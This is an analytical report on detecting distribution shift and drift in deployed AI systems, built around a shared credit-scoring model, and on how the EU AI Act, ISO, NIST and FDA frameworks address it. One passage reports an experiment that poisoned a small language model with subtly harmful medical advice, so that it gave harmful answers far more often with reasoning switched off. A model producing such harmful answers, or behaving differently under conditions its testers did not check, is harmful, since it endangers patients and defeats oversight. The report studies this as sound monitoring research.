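Suppose a lender tests 50 features of its applicants for shift every day and raises an alarm whenever a p-value falls below 0.05. Even if nothing has changed, it should expect 2.5 false alarms a day (50 × 0.05), or more than 900 a year. If the features are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm a day is 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

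A standard correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With a limit of 0.1% per feature, the lender would have a false alarm on at most 5% of days, or about 18 days a year. To keep the chance below 5% for the whole year, it would have to divide by all 18,250 tests. A feature would then need to move by about 4.7 standard errors to set off an alarm, instead of about 2, so the lender would miss more small but real changes.

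A lender can run fewer tests by monitoring only the features that most affect the model's predictions, or by testing weekly. It can also require both a small p-value and a minimum size of change before raising an alarm, which prevents alarms over trivial changes in large samples. These methods don't identify which shifts do harm. Leest and colleagues note that engineers rely on drift measures even though these correlate only weakly with losses in performance.

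### Telling harmful from harmless shift

Some researchers look for disagreement between models instead of measuring the shift itself. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, train a model that can generate many slightly different versions of itself, all consistent with what it learned. They measure how often the most divergent version disagrees with the main model on each of many samples of familiar data, which gives a normal range. After deployment, they compute the same rate for new inputs and raise an alarm if it is unusually high. They expect the versions to disagree most where the training data gave little guidance.

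One test of this method used hospital records and a model that predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little accuracy in later years, and the method raised few alarms. A model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 lost accuracy on other age groups, and the method detected the problem. The method was less dependable on small samples. On a heart-disease dataset, it caught an average of 69% of harmful shifts when given 50 patients at a time, but the rate varied widely between runs.

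The method still calculates disagreement from inputs alone. If default rates double but the applicants look the same, the versions will disagree as often as before. The method can therefore separate harmful from harmless changes in the mix of applicants, but it cannot detect a pure concept shift.

Conformal test martingales work like a running bet that new cases will differ from earlier ones. The stake grows if they do, so a large stake is evidence of change. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that these bets can miss a harmful shift entirely if it happens before monitoring starts, because all the monitored cases then resemble one another. A lender that starts monitoring in the middle of a recession could miss a shift this way. Podkopaev and Ramdas also found that when a shift came shortly after monitoring started, only a small fraction of the bets detected it, even though it cut accuracy by more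 than 10%.

*WATCH* (2025) extends the approach by giving past cases different weights, so the test can adapt to mild changes in the inputs and react to more serious ones. The test is also meant to help diagnose whether a harmful change is a concept shift or an extreme covariate shift. In credit, it could identify a concept shift only after outcomes were known.

### Language models and agents

The provider of a language model may also change it without telling users. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 online access points to language models, run by ten providers, every hour for more than four months. They sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens (words or parts of words). These probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages from adjacent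 24-hour periods and flagged only very large jumps.

The study found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with publicly available weights, which users might expect to be more stable. No provider confirmed a specific change; two declined to give details and two did not reply. The method would cost about $0.14 a year per model at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for the two alternatives tested. However, only 23% of the working access points on OpenRouter, a large gateway to such models, supplied the probabilities the method needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the case where users receive only the model's answers.

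This kind of test shows that something has changed but not whether the answers are worse. To find that out, the user needs to run a fixed set of test cases on every version. *RADE* (2026) suggests measuring the share of requests for which the old and new versions produce different outcomes, such as one answering and the other passing the case to a human.

The same statistic works for the credit model. Suppose an update moves 100 of 1,000 test applicants from the low-risk to the high-risk band and another 100 from high to low. The mix is still 80/20 and the PSI is 0, but the outcome has changed for 20% of applicants. That percentage does not show which version was right, and it misses changes in the content of an answer when the type of outcome stays the same.

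Random variation in a language model's answers can look like drift. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) questioned each unchanged model twice to measure how much the results differed by chance. With 30 basic questions, each in six wordings, the smallest drift Kaplan could reliably detect ranged from about 3 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model and its settings. Halving the smallest detectable drift would take four times as many questions. A monitoring report of "no change" should therefore include the largest change that could have been missed.

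A model's settings can also hide drift. Kaplan trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice of which 75% was subtly harmful. The model then gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with step-by-step reasoning on, and to 42% with it off. A company that tested the model with reasoning on and later switched it off to save money would have tested it under the wrong conditions. Kaplan studied only two small models and caused the drift deliberately, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger commercial systems.

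Many companies use one language model to judge another's answers, and the judge may change too. *MOSS* (2026), a monitoring system for search and recommendations, therefore records the judge's identity with every run and compares the new scores with two historical baselines. If the scores change suddenly, an analyst can check whether the judge changed before attributing the difference to the system under test.

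AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, need records of their actions as well as their answers. *Agent Drift* (2026) argues that measuring their accuracy and speed is not enough. *DriftGuard* (2026) looks at how an agent's stored memories change its behaviour. It distinguishes action drift, a change in the agent's next step, such as which tool it uses or what details it enters, from outcome drift, a change in whether it completes the task safely. An agent that checks an applicant's documents in a different order may still reach the same result, but one that skips an identity check may not.

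### What practitioners told NIST

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes what practitioners find difficult about monitoring. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by theme. The report does not set requirements or test any methods.

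Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories:

- **Functionality:** whether the system still works as intended.
- **Operations:** whether the service and its infrastructure remain consistent.
- **Human factors:** how people interact with the system, and whether its outputs are clear and of good quality.
- **Security:** whether the system is open to attack or misuse.
- **Compliance:** whether it follows the relevant laws, standards and guidelines.
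- **Large-scale impacts:** whether its wider effects help or harm people.

The problems described above fall mostly under functionality. Participants struggled to detect drift, and one asked how to tell "when a model becomes stale". They also lacked reliable ground truth, which, according to the literature, is often late, expensive or unavailable after deployment. Some effects appear only after long tracking, which requires more logging and staff time.

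Participants wanted clearer baselines and thresholds for triggering a review or correction, but the report recommends no values, partly because monitoring depends so much on how a model is used. A PSI of 0.196 might justify a quick look at a marketing model but an urgent review of a lending model. Still, participants complained that they had no trusted standards for choosing methods, and that having different measures for each use made common tools harder to build.

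How often to monitor was another open question. Participants asked whether checks should follow a calendar or respond to events, and whether "continuous" monitoring had to be continuous. The credit example suggests using both scheduled and event-driven checks. A monthly check can reveal slow drift, but a sharp rise in interest rates is a reason to investigate immediately, even if the PSI is still 0.

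Several obstacles to detecting shift are organisational. Companies may not want to pay for monitoring or share unflattering results, and many struggle to hire people who can do the work. Those who use a model often can't see its training data or inner workings, while its developer may not know how they use it. Detailed logs can also expose private information. In its announcement of 9 March 2026, *New Report*, NIST highlighted the lack of trusted guidelines, poor information sharing and the difficulty of detecting drift.

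Diffuse harm is especially hard to monitor. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who ask how an incident report could capture harm that is spread across thousands of people and may be invisible in any one case. If the ten lenders' model wrongly refuses 1% of 100,000 applicants, 1,000 people lose access to credit, but each sees only a refusal that might have been justified. A lender would have to compare groups of similar applicants to find the pattern, and it would still lack repayment data for the applicants it refused.

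The report covers an AI system and the components that interact with it directly, but excludes measurements of the wider AI ecosystem, such as how widely organisations have adopted a model. Its large-scale category includes the effects of one system on many people, but a lender that followed all six categories could still fail to discover that nine competitors depend on the same score.

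## What the frameworks require when conditions change

A lender may know how to detect distribution shift but have no duty to look for it. Each framework's requirements can be summarized by what someone must monitor, how often, what triggers a new assessment, who must act, and what happens if nobody does.

### Review and monitoring under the AI Act

Article 9 of the EU AI Act makes risk management a continuous process with "regular systematic review and updating". In the text that the European Commission publishes, the provider must also evaluate any further risks found in its monitoring data. The duty to adopt risk controls refers only to risks from the provider's own analysis of known and foreseeable dangers, which leaves a small gap. That gap should close in the next round of analysis, because a risk that monitoring has revealed is by then a known risk.

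The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The provider has to declare the accuracy level and the metric in the instructions, so a lender can check the system's performance against that figure. How useful this check is depends on the metric. If the credit model's provider declares only an AUC, the model will still look consistent after default rates double. A declared default rate for each band would expose the problem once the outcomes were known.

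Article 15 also requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Backup and fail-safe plans are one optional way to achieve this. The article's rule on feedback loops applies only to systems that keep learning after release.

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires post-market monitoring so that the provider can find out whether the system still complies. The provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's lifetime, including, where relevant, its interaction with other AI systems. The provider must also write a monitoring plan and keep it in the technical documentation. The article specifies no statistic, interval or threshold, so a provider that computes the PSI every month and one that asks lenders for default figures once a year could both argue that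 they comply.

Only the lenders know who defaulted, so the provider depends on them for its best evidence. Article 26 of the Act requires deployers to monitor a system in line with the provider's instructions and to pass on relevant information. A lender that has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. A bank satisfies the monitoring requirement by following the internal governance rules in financial services law, so the practical detail for the ten lenders may lie outside the AI Act.

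Article 20 requires a provider that has reason to believe its system no longer complies to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. This is consistent with the European Commission's *Recital 155*, which aims to let providers take corrective action in good time. Breaching Article 15 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of global turnover, according to *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, an online compliance guide from myctrl.tools. An authority would still have to show that accuracy had fallen below an "appropriate" level, which the provider chose.

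### Which changes call for a new assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider carries out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) that a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose.

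This test covers only changes to the system, not changes in the world around it. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples. If default rates double while the credit model stays frozen, Article 43 does not require a new assessment, because nobody has modified the system. Retraining the model to repair it may require one. A provider can therefore avoid the cost of an assessment by leaving a failing model alone, at least until the duty to correct non-compliance requires it to act.

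Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as a substantial modification if the provider "pre-determined" them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. A credit model that engineers retrain once a year doesn't obviously qualify for this exception, because Recital 128 describes learning as *automatic* adaptation. The retraining may still not count as a substantial modification, since the definition of that term excludes any change the provider planned. In both cases, as CERRE points out, the change must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

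It is difficult to tell whether an ordinary update counts as a substantial modification. CERRE gives the hypothetical example of an employer that retrains its tool for ranking job applicants on the latest 12 months of applications, which slightly alters the tool's accuracy for different groups. In other variants, the employer lowers the shortlist cut-off using the vendor's own settings, or the vendor swaps in a newer language model. CERRE does not give a firm verdict on any of these cases. It recommends that regulators publish criteria, examples of updates that do and do not count, and, where feasible, numerical thresholds. The EU's AI Office is working on guidelines, and Spain's AI agency, AESIA, covers substantial modification in its guide to conformity assessment.

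A deployer that makes a substantial modification to a system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. A lender that adjusts the boundary between the low-risk and high-risk bands might make such a modification without realising it. Wording added to the Act in July 2026 expressly requires the original provider to tell the new one about "known limitations and failure modes", which could include poor performance in a recession. For credit scoring, this duty starts in December 2027.

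CERRE also observes that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. The credit company could declare that it will retrain the model every year "on recent loans", with no limit on how much the results may change. No outsider has to approve this, because Article 43 lets providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance. The same company therefore decides which changes to declare in advance and, later, whether it kept to them.

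Even a well-planned update to one AI system can cause problems in another that depends on it. In CERRE's hospital example, one system scores patients' risk before surgery, and a second uses that score to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. The first system's provider recalibrates it on data from newer patients under a change plan declared in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. The second system now receives scores unlike those in its validation data and may detect deterioration less reliably, but its provider has no modification to assess because the second system itself hasn't changed.

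### When the duties start

The European Union's 2026 amendment to the AI Act moved the start of the main duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Both dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the high-risk classification, Articles 9 and 15, and the duties of providers and deployers.

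Articles 43 and 72 are in other parts of the Act, so the amendment did not postpone them, and most of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. The legislation tracker page *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, from Digital Policy Alert, therefore treats monitoring as already compulsory for certain AI systems in regulated products. This reading follows the dates but is hard to put into practice, because the provider would be monitoring compliance with requirements that do not yet apply, in a system that the Act does not yet classify as high-risk.

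The amendment also weakened the rules on the monitoring plan. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template. The Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template, although the plan itself remains compulsory. The stated reason is to let providers fit monitoring to their own organisation, but an authority comparing several credit models may find different measures in every plan. Providers of Annex III systems will also have only three months between the guidance deadline and the start of their main duties.

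Systems already on the market have a broader exemption. It covers every unit of the same type and model, provided that at least one unit was lawfully on sale before the high-risk duties began. If the credit company sells its model to one lender on 1 December 2027, it can sell the same design to the other nine in 2028 without taking on those duties. The exemption ends only when the design changes significantly, which a recital to the Act treats as equivalent to a substantial modification. The models that have gone longest without an update, and so have had the most time to drift, can therefore remain outside the rules. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

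Not every country is ready to enforce the Act either. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists five countries that, a year after the deadline for designating authorities, had notified the Commission of their single contact point for the Act. It lists three more whose notifications were awaiting a final national decision.

### What the standards add

Technical standards could supply the intervals and thresholds that the Act leaves out. CEN-CENELEC's draft risk standard, prEN 18228, which could still change, repeats the Act's phrase about regular systematic review. One clause covers risk management over the system's life cycle, and another covers activities before and after release in three stages: collecting information, reviewing it and taking action. The process also includes monitoring whether risk controls remain effective. For the credit model, that means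 checking that underwriters still have time to catch its mistakes, as well as checking the model itself. But the provider sets its own levels of acceptable risk, so it largely decides how bad a result has to be before it acts.

The standard on accuracy and robustness is much less advanced. DIN, the German standards body, still lists prEN 18229-2 under the title "Accuracy and robustness" in its *AI trustworthiness framework*, but the abstract now describes a standard on transparency, with a draft due in January 2027. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* has already changed the title to "Transparency". The original subject seems to have moved into two new projects, Part 4 on accuracy and Part 5 on robustness. DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for both. That left 16 months to write, consult on and approve the standards before the provider's credit model has to "perform consistently".

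In the meantime, engineers can use the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks, which the appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* recommends for Article 15. Part 1 surveys the available methods. Part 2, which appeared in Britain as BSI's *Draft BS ENISO/IEC 24029-2 Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2022), covers formal methods, which prove a property mathematically instead of testing examples. A typical proof shows that small errors in an input x cannot change the model's answer f(x):

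f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with |x′ − x| ≤ ε

Here x′ is the input with an error in it, and ε is the largest error that the proof allows. In a simple points-based credit score, for example, if an applicant is 12 points above the cut-off and each 1% of income is worth two points, no income error smaller than 6% can move the applicant below the cut-off. For a neural network, software has to calculate the range of possible outputs layer by layer.

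Proofs of this kind protect against typing mistakes and noisy data. They cannot show that 2% of the low-risk band will default next year, because they concern the model's answers, not what borrowers do afterwards. A credit model could pass every such check and still fail under concept shift.

ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard that organisations can be certified against, is less technical and has a broader trigger for reassessment. An organisation must repeat its AI risk assessment "at planned intervals" and when significant changes occur. The standard does not limit these to changes in the AI system, so a lender could reasonably include a jump in interest rates. According to its guidance on operating AI systems, a model's performance can change through data drift or concept drift even if the model has stopped learning, and monitoring can show when it needs retraining. The organisation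 still chooses the interval and decides which changes are significant. If it ignores its own schedule, an auditor can withhold or withdraw the certificate, but there is no fine.

ISO/IEC 23894 adapts the general risk standard ISO 31000 to AI. It advises organisations to plan ongoing monitoring and periodic review, make clear who is responsible, and connect risk management to each stage of a system's life. It contains no requirements for an auditor to check.

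### The NIST framework

NIST's framework is a set of desired outcomes, which an organisation can adopt in whole or in part. The outcomes for systems already in use fall mainly under two of the framework's four functions, MEASURE and MANAGE.

Under MEASURE, the organisation monitors a system's functionality and behaviour "when in production". It also regularly tracks existing, unanticipated and emergent risks, and documents how far the system's results generalise beyond the conditions in which it was developed. A provider that followed the last point would have to tell the ten lenders that it had tested the credit model only on ordinary years.

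Under MANAGE, the organisation carries out a monitoring plan that covers user feedback, appeals, incident response, recovery and system retirement. It also gives specific people the responsibility and authority to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use. Other MANAGE outcomes extend monitoring to third-party products and pre-trained models, so they apply to a lender that bought its model as well as to the company that built it.

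The organisation decides how often to carry out reviews, and it faces no penalty for ignoring the framework unless a contract or a law requires it to comply. Neither the framework nor NIST's later report on monitoring gives numerical thresholds. The draft successor has not yet replaced the 2023 text.

### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most specific system for deciding in advance how a model may change. Normally, a manufacturer needs new clearance or approval before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since a 2022 change in the law, the manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without applying again.

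The FDA's guidance, which it finalised in December 2024 for devices that use AI, recommends three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** the particular changes the manufacturer intends to make, which should be few enough and specific enough to test.
- **Modification protocol:** how it will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate the new version and release it, including the results that the new version must achieve.
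- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes in combination.

If a new version misses its targets, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release that version. A significant change that the plan does not cover needs a new application, and the FDA can take action against a device changed without one.

A credit provider could write a similar plan for updating the default rates of the two bands every year. The plan might allow rates of 1–3% in the low-risk band and 8–18% in the high-risk band, and require each prediction to come within half a percentage point of the true rate on recent loans not used for the update. A gradual rise in the low-risk rate from 2% to 2.5% would fit the plan. If both rates doubled, to 4% and 24%, they would fall outside the allowed ranges, and the provider would need a new assessment in the middle of a recession.

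The provider could widen the limits to include a recession, but it would then have to show in advance that an update would be safe under conditions for which it has little data. Regulators therefore have good reason to keep such plans narrow, though narrow plans are more useful for drift than for crises.

The FDA's approach differs from Article 43(4) mainly in who checks the plan. An FDA reviewer examines the manufacturer's limits before the device goes on sale, while a credit provider in the EU assesses its own. Neither approach requires anyone to update a model. A change plan is voluntary and applies only once the manufacturer decides to make a change, so someone must first notice that the model needs one.

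### Gradual drift and sudden crises

These texts seem better suited to gradual drift than to a crisis because they rely on regular reviews. If a default rate takes five years to double, a lender that reviews its model every year has several chances to respond before the error becomes large.

Suppose the rate doubles suddenly, at a random point in the year. The next annual review, six months away on average, will probably show little sign of the change because no loan made since then has a complete 12-month record. A lender that waits for complete records will see the change only at the second review, 12 to 24 months after it happened. Both lenders have reviewed their models regularly, as Article 9 requires.

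The AI Act's trigger for reassessment has the same weakness, because a crisis can make a model unreliable without anyone modifying it. Articles 9, 15, 43 and 72 also do not mention emergencies, surges in demand or staff shortages. Article 15 comes closest, by referring to backup and fail-safe plans, which are optional for providers.

A defender of the Act can reply that its general wording already covers both kinds of change. Article 9 covers "reasonably foreseeable" risks, and a recession is foreseeable even if no one can predict its date. A duty that lasts throughout a system's lifetime also applies in an emergency. A crisis can disrupt a system's performance, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) concludes that Article 15 requires resilience against such disruptions, although it also identifies legal shortcomings in the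 provisions. The NIST framework more explicitly calls for a system to be able to fail safely when it operates "beyond its knowledge limits", and for organisations to have procedures for recovering from previously unknown risks.

General wording also has a practical advantage, because it can cover crises that legislators did not foresee. Legislators who listed particular crises would probably have based the list on the last one. Before 2020, few would have thought to include payment pauses that make credit records misleading.

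The reply is persuasive about scope, because a provider that ignored recessions could not defend itself by saying that Article 9 never mentions them. But the article does not specify which recession to test, how much accuracy the model may lose, or how quickly a lender must switch to another method. The texts leave similar details open for drift, but routine data collection, review and model updates will usually catch drift eventually. In a crisis, the same routine may catch the problem only after lenders have made most of the bad decisions. Financial supervisors go further by asking banks to test severe scenarios in advance.

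Providers could do more under the Act's existing wording, because Article 9 covers risks that they can reduce by giving deployers adequate technical information. The credit company could tell lenders to review the model whenever interest rates rise by two percentage points within six months, and to stop relying on the low-risk band until they have done so. The Act does not specifically require this instruction, but it would take little effort to provide, and lenders could act on it before defaults occur.

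### The five answers compared

| Framework | What to watch | How often | What triggers reassessment | Who must act | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Performance and continued compliance | Continuously, with "regular" review but no set interval | Substantial modification of the system | Provider, with information from deployers | Fines or withdrawal from the market, once the duties apply |
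| Draft prEN 18228 | Information from use, and whether controls still work | "Regular" review | New information that the provider judges important | Provider | No penalty of its own |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | System performance and whatever else the organisation selects | At planned intervals | Significant changes, including outside the system | The organisation | It may lose its certificate |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Risks and controls over the life cycle | Ongoing monitoring and periodic review | Left to the organisation | The organisation | Nothing, as it is guidance |
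| NIST framework | Behaviour in use, and new or unexpected risks | The organisation decides | Results inconsistent with intended use | People the organisation names | Nothing, unless a contract or law requires it |
| FDA change plans | Measures named in the plan | As the plan specifies | A significant change outside the plan | Manufacturer, under a plan the FDA has authorised | No penalty under the plan for leaving a model unchanged |

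## How a failure spreads from one AI system to others

CERRE's hospital example showed how an update to one AI system can disrupt another that uses its output. Failures can also spread between organisations that exchange no data. They spread in four main ways. Several systems may share a model or supplier, one system's output may be another's input, systems may react to each other's actions, and a failure may overload the people or backups that take over.

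### A shared model or supplier

This route starts with a flaw in something many organisations use, such as a bug in the credit model or a fault at the data centre that runs it. All ten lenders already depend on the faulty part, so the result is a common-cause failure, in which nothing has to pass from one lender to the next.

Suppose each lender's model has a 5% chance of a serious failure in any one year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten models fail in the same year is

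0.05¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 10 trillion

Now suppose half of each lender's 5% risk comes from a flaw in the shared model. Each year, there is a 2.5% chance that this flaw affects all ten lenders at once.

| | Independent failures | Half from a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given lender's model fails | 5% | 5% |
| Expected number of failures a year | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a year with no failures | 60% | 75% |
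| Chance that all ten fail | About 1 in 10 trillion | About 2.5% |

An assessor who studies one lender finds a 5% chance of failure in both cases, and adding up ten such assessments gives 0.5 expected failures in both. Someone has to examine how often the lenders fail together to tell the cases apart.

Past experience may mislead supervisors. A market whose lenders share a flaw has more years without any failure than one whose lenders don't, so it usually looks calmer. A supervisor who watched all ten lenders for a decade would have a 78% chance of never seeing the shared flaw cause a failure.

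The beta factor is reliability engineers' term for the share of the failure probability that comes from common causes. It is 50% in this example, but even a beta factor of 1% would raise the chance of all ten failing to about 1 in 2,000. An assessor who assumes independence can therefore underestimate that chance by a factor of billions, even when the overlap is small.

Staggered updates can stop some of these failures. If the provider sends a new version to one lender a week before the others, that lender may find a bug before it reaches the other nine. However, a week is too short to reveal that the model underestimates defaults, and staggering updates does not help with a flaw that was in the model from the start.

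### Different models with the same mistakes

Lenders could also buy different models, but this helps only if the models make different mistakes, and language models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both got it wrong. Across 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. Across 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13%.

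Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when different companies made them. Random choice is a low benchmark, though, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The agreement rules out independent errors but does not prove that the models share a particular defect.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* found a similar pattern in forecasting. The 2026 paper compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. For n forecasters whose errors are equally large and have correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts is worth as much as having

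n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. Some of the correlation comes from the events themselves, since a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Using different models can still help. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated employers that used language models to rank CVs for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If all employers used the same model, they would interview the same people, and 75% of applicants would get no interview. When 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.3% (0.75²⁰). Some of the excluded 20% may have been unsuitable for the job.

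These measurements come from real AI models, but on test questions and simulated decisions. They don't provide a beta factor for credit models. Estimating one would require data from the models lenders use.

### Algorithmic monoculture

When many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a single crop that one disease can destroy. The obvious danger is a sudden shock, but *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that a monoculture can also do harm in normal conditions.

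In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one candidate, and chance decides which firm hires first. Each firm can rely on its own human reviewers or buy an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking, while the firms' reviewers make independent mistakes. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two general conditions, there is always a level of algorithm accuracy at which each firm does best by choosing the algorithm, even though the two firms would hire better people overall if both used reviewers.

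Suppose there are three candidates and only one is any good. Each firm's reviewers rank that person first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60.5% of the time. Under the Mallows model, a standard description of ranking errors, a firm's chance of hiring the good candidate is:

| | Rival uses reviewers | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses reviewers | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 46.5% | 43.9% |

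Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But if both use it, each has a 43.9% chance of hiring the good candidate, slightly less than the 44.2% if both used reviewers. When the shared algorithm ranks the good candidate last, both firms miss that person, whereas with separate reviewers the second firm gets an independent assessment.

The loss in this example is small and occurs only within a narrow range. An algorithm that ranked the good candidate first 62% of the time would already do better than two sets of reviewers. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible welfare loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there.

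Raghavan has since co-written a defence of monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that critics have overstated the danger that it shuts people out. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten are left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. A shared algorithm may also make discrimination easier to find and correct, because investigators have only one ranking to examine.

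The argument about numbers depends on a fixed number of places, which suits hiring better than credit. If each lender approves everybody above a cut-off, an applicant has more chances to pass when the lenders use different models. Hedden and Raghavan accept this, but object that in hiring it would mean that using different algorithms creates more jobs. Lenders can add loans more easily than employers can add jobs, although their capital limits them and some of the extra borrowers will default.

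Hedden and Raghavan also accept that several different algorithms can use more information than a single one of similar quality. They propose combining the algorithms into one "ensemble" that every firm would use. An ensemble can match or beat the separate algorithms, though Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether it is practical. For the ten lenders, it might correct the credit model's errors on irregular incomes. But if one company ran the ensemble, an outage there would still stop all ten lenders.

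### When providers go down

Outages are easier to observe than shared blind spots, and they appear to be getting more common. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) reports that four major AI apps had 51 high-disruption days in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier. A day counts as high-disruption if users report more than ten times the app's median number of problems. Some of the increase may come from growing use, because more users can file more reports.

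The best-documented recent failure of a shared supplier was in ordinary cloud software, so it is only an analogy for AI. On 19 and 20 October 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) had a major outage in its Northern Virginia region. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) reports that the outage lasted over 15 hours and disrupted services including Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. It also reports that some customers in every AWS region could not query their Redshift databases for about an hour and a half, because a defect made Redshift look up users through a service in Northern Virginia. Customers could easily have missed this dependence, and even those who had chosen another region to avoid this kind of problem could have been affected.

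Redundancy worked better for customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions. They could still use those copies, although updates to and from Northern Virginia arrived late.

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. The companies attributed these service failures to infrastructure, not to the models' answers. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a routing error and Anthropic referred to an "infrastructure issue". SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Nobody has publicly confirmed a common cause. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* adds that the public status pages of Microsoft Azure, AWS and Cloudflare showed no major incident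 at the time.

Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to fail at once. A rough calculation for two of them shows how unusual. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives uptimes over 90 days of 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Claude's website. If their outages were independent, both services would be down together for about

0.36% × 0.6% × 90 days ≈ 2.8 minutes

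in that period. On 3 September, OpenAI's routing error lasted 34 minutes, all of them during Claude's outage. That is about as much overlap as independent outages would produce in three years, so coincidence remains possible. Providers may also be more likely to fail at the same time because they all face heavy demand during working hours.

Many businesses keep a second AI provider as a backup. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, points out that switching helps little when several services fail together. A lender with two providers therefore needs to know whether both rent the same data centre, which the providers' public statements may not reveal.

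### One system's output as another's input

A failure spreads when one system makes an error and the next uses the incorrect output as if it were correct. In the earlier example, where a language model misclassified a benefit payment, the credit model would turn the resulting low income figure into a poor score, and a third system could turn that score into a refusal. The second and third systems would both be working correctly, but from a wrong number. To stop the chain, a person or another system must check the income figure against independent evidence, such as a payslip.

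*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that such errors can grow at every step, because language-model agents typically accept flawed input that a human colleague might question. Experiments with groups of agents suggest that the damage depends heavily on how the agents are connected.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent faulty in each of six systems using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The tasks were programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts. Performance fell by 23.7% in chains, where each agent reports only to the next, and by 10.5% in flat groups, where all the agents talk to each other. It fell by only 5.5% in hierarchies, where a senior agent compares several answers. The drop was largest in programming, at 22.6%, because a small mistake can stop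 a whole program from working.

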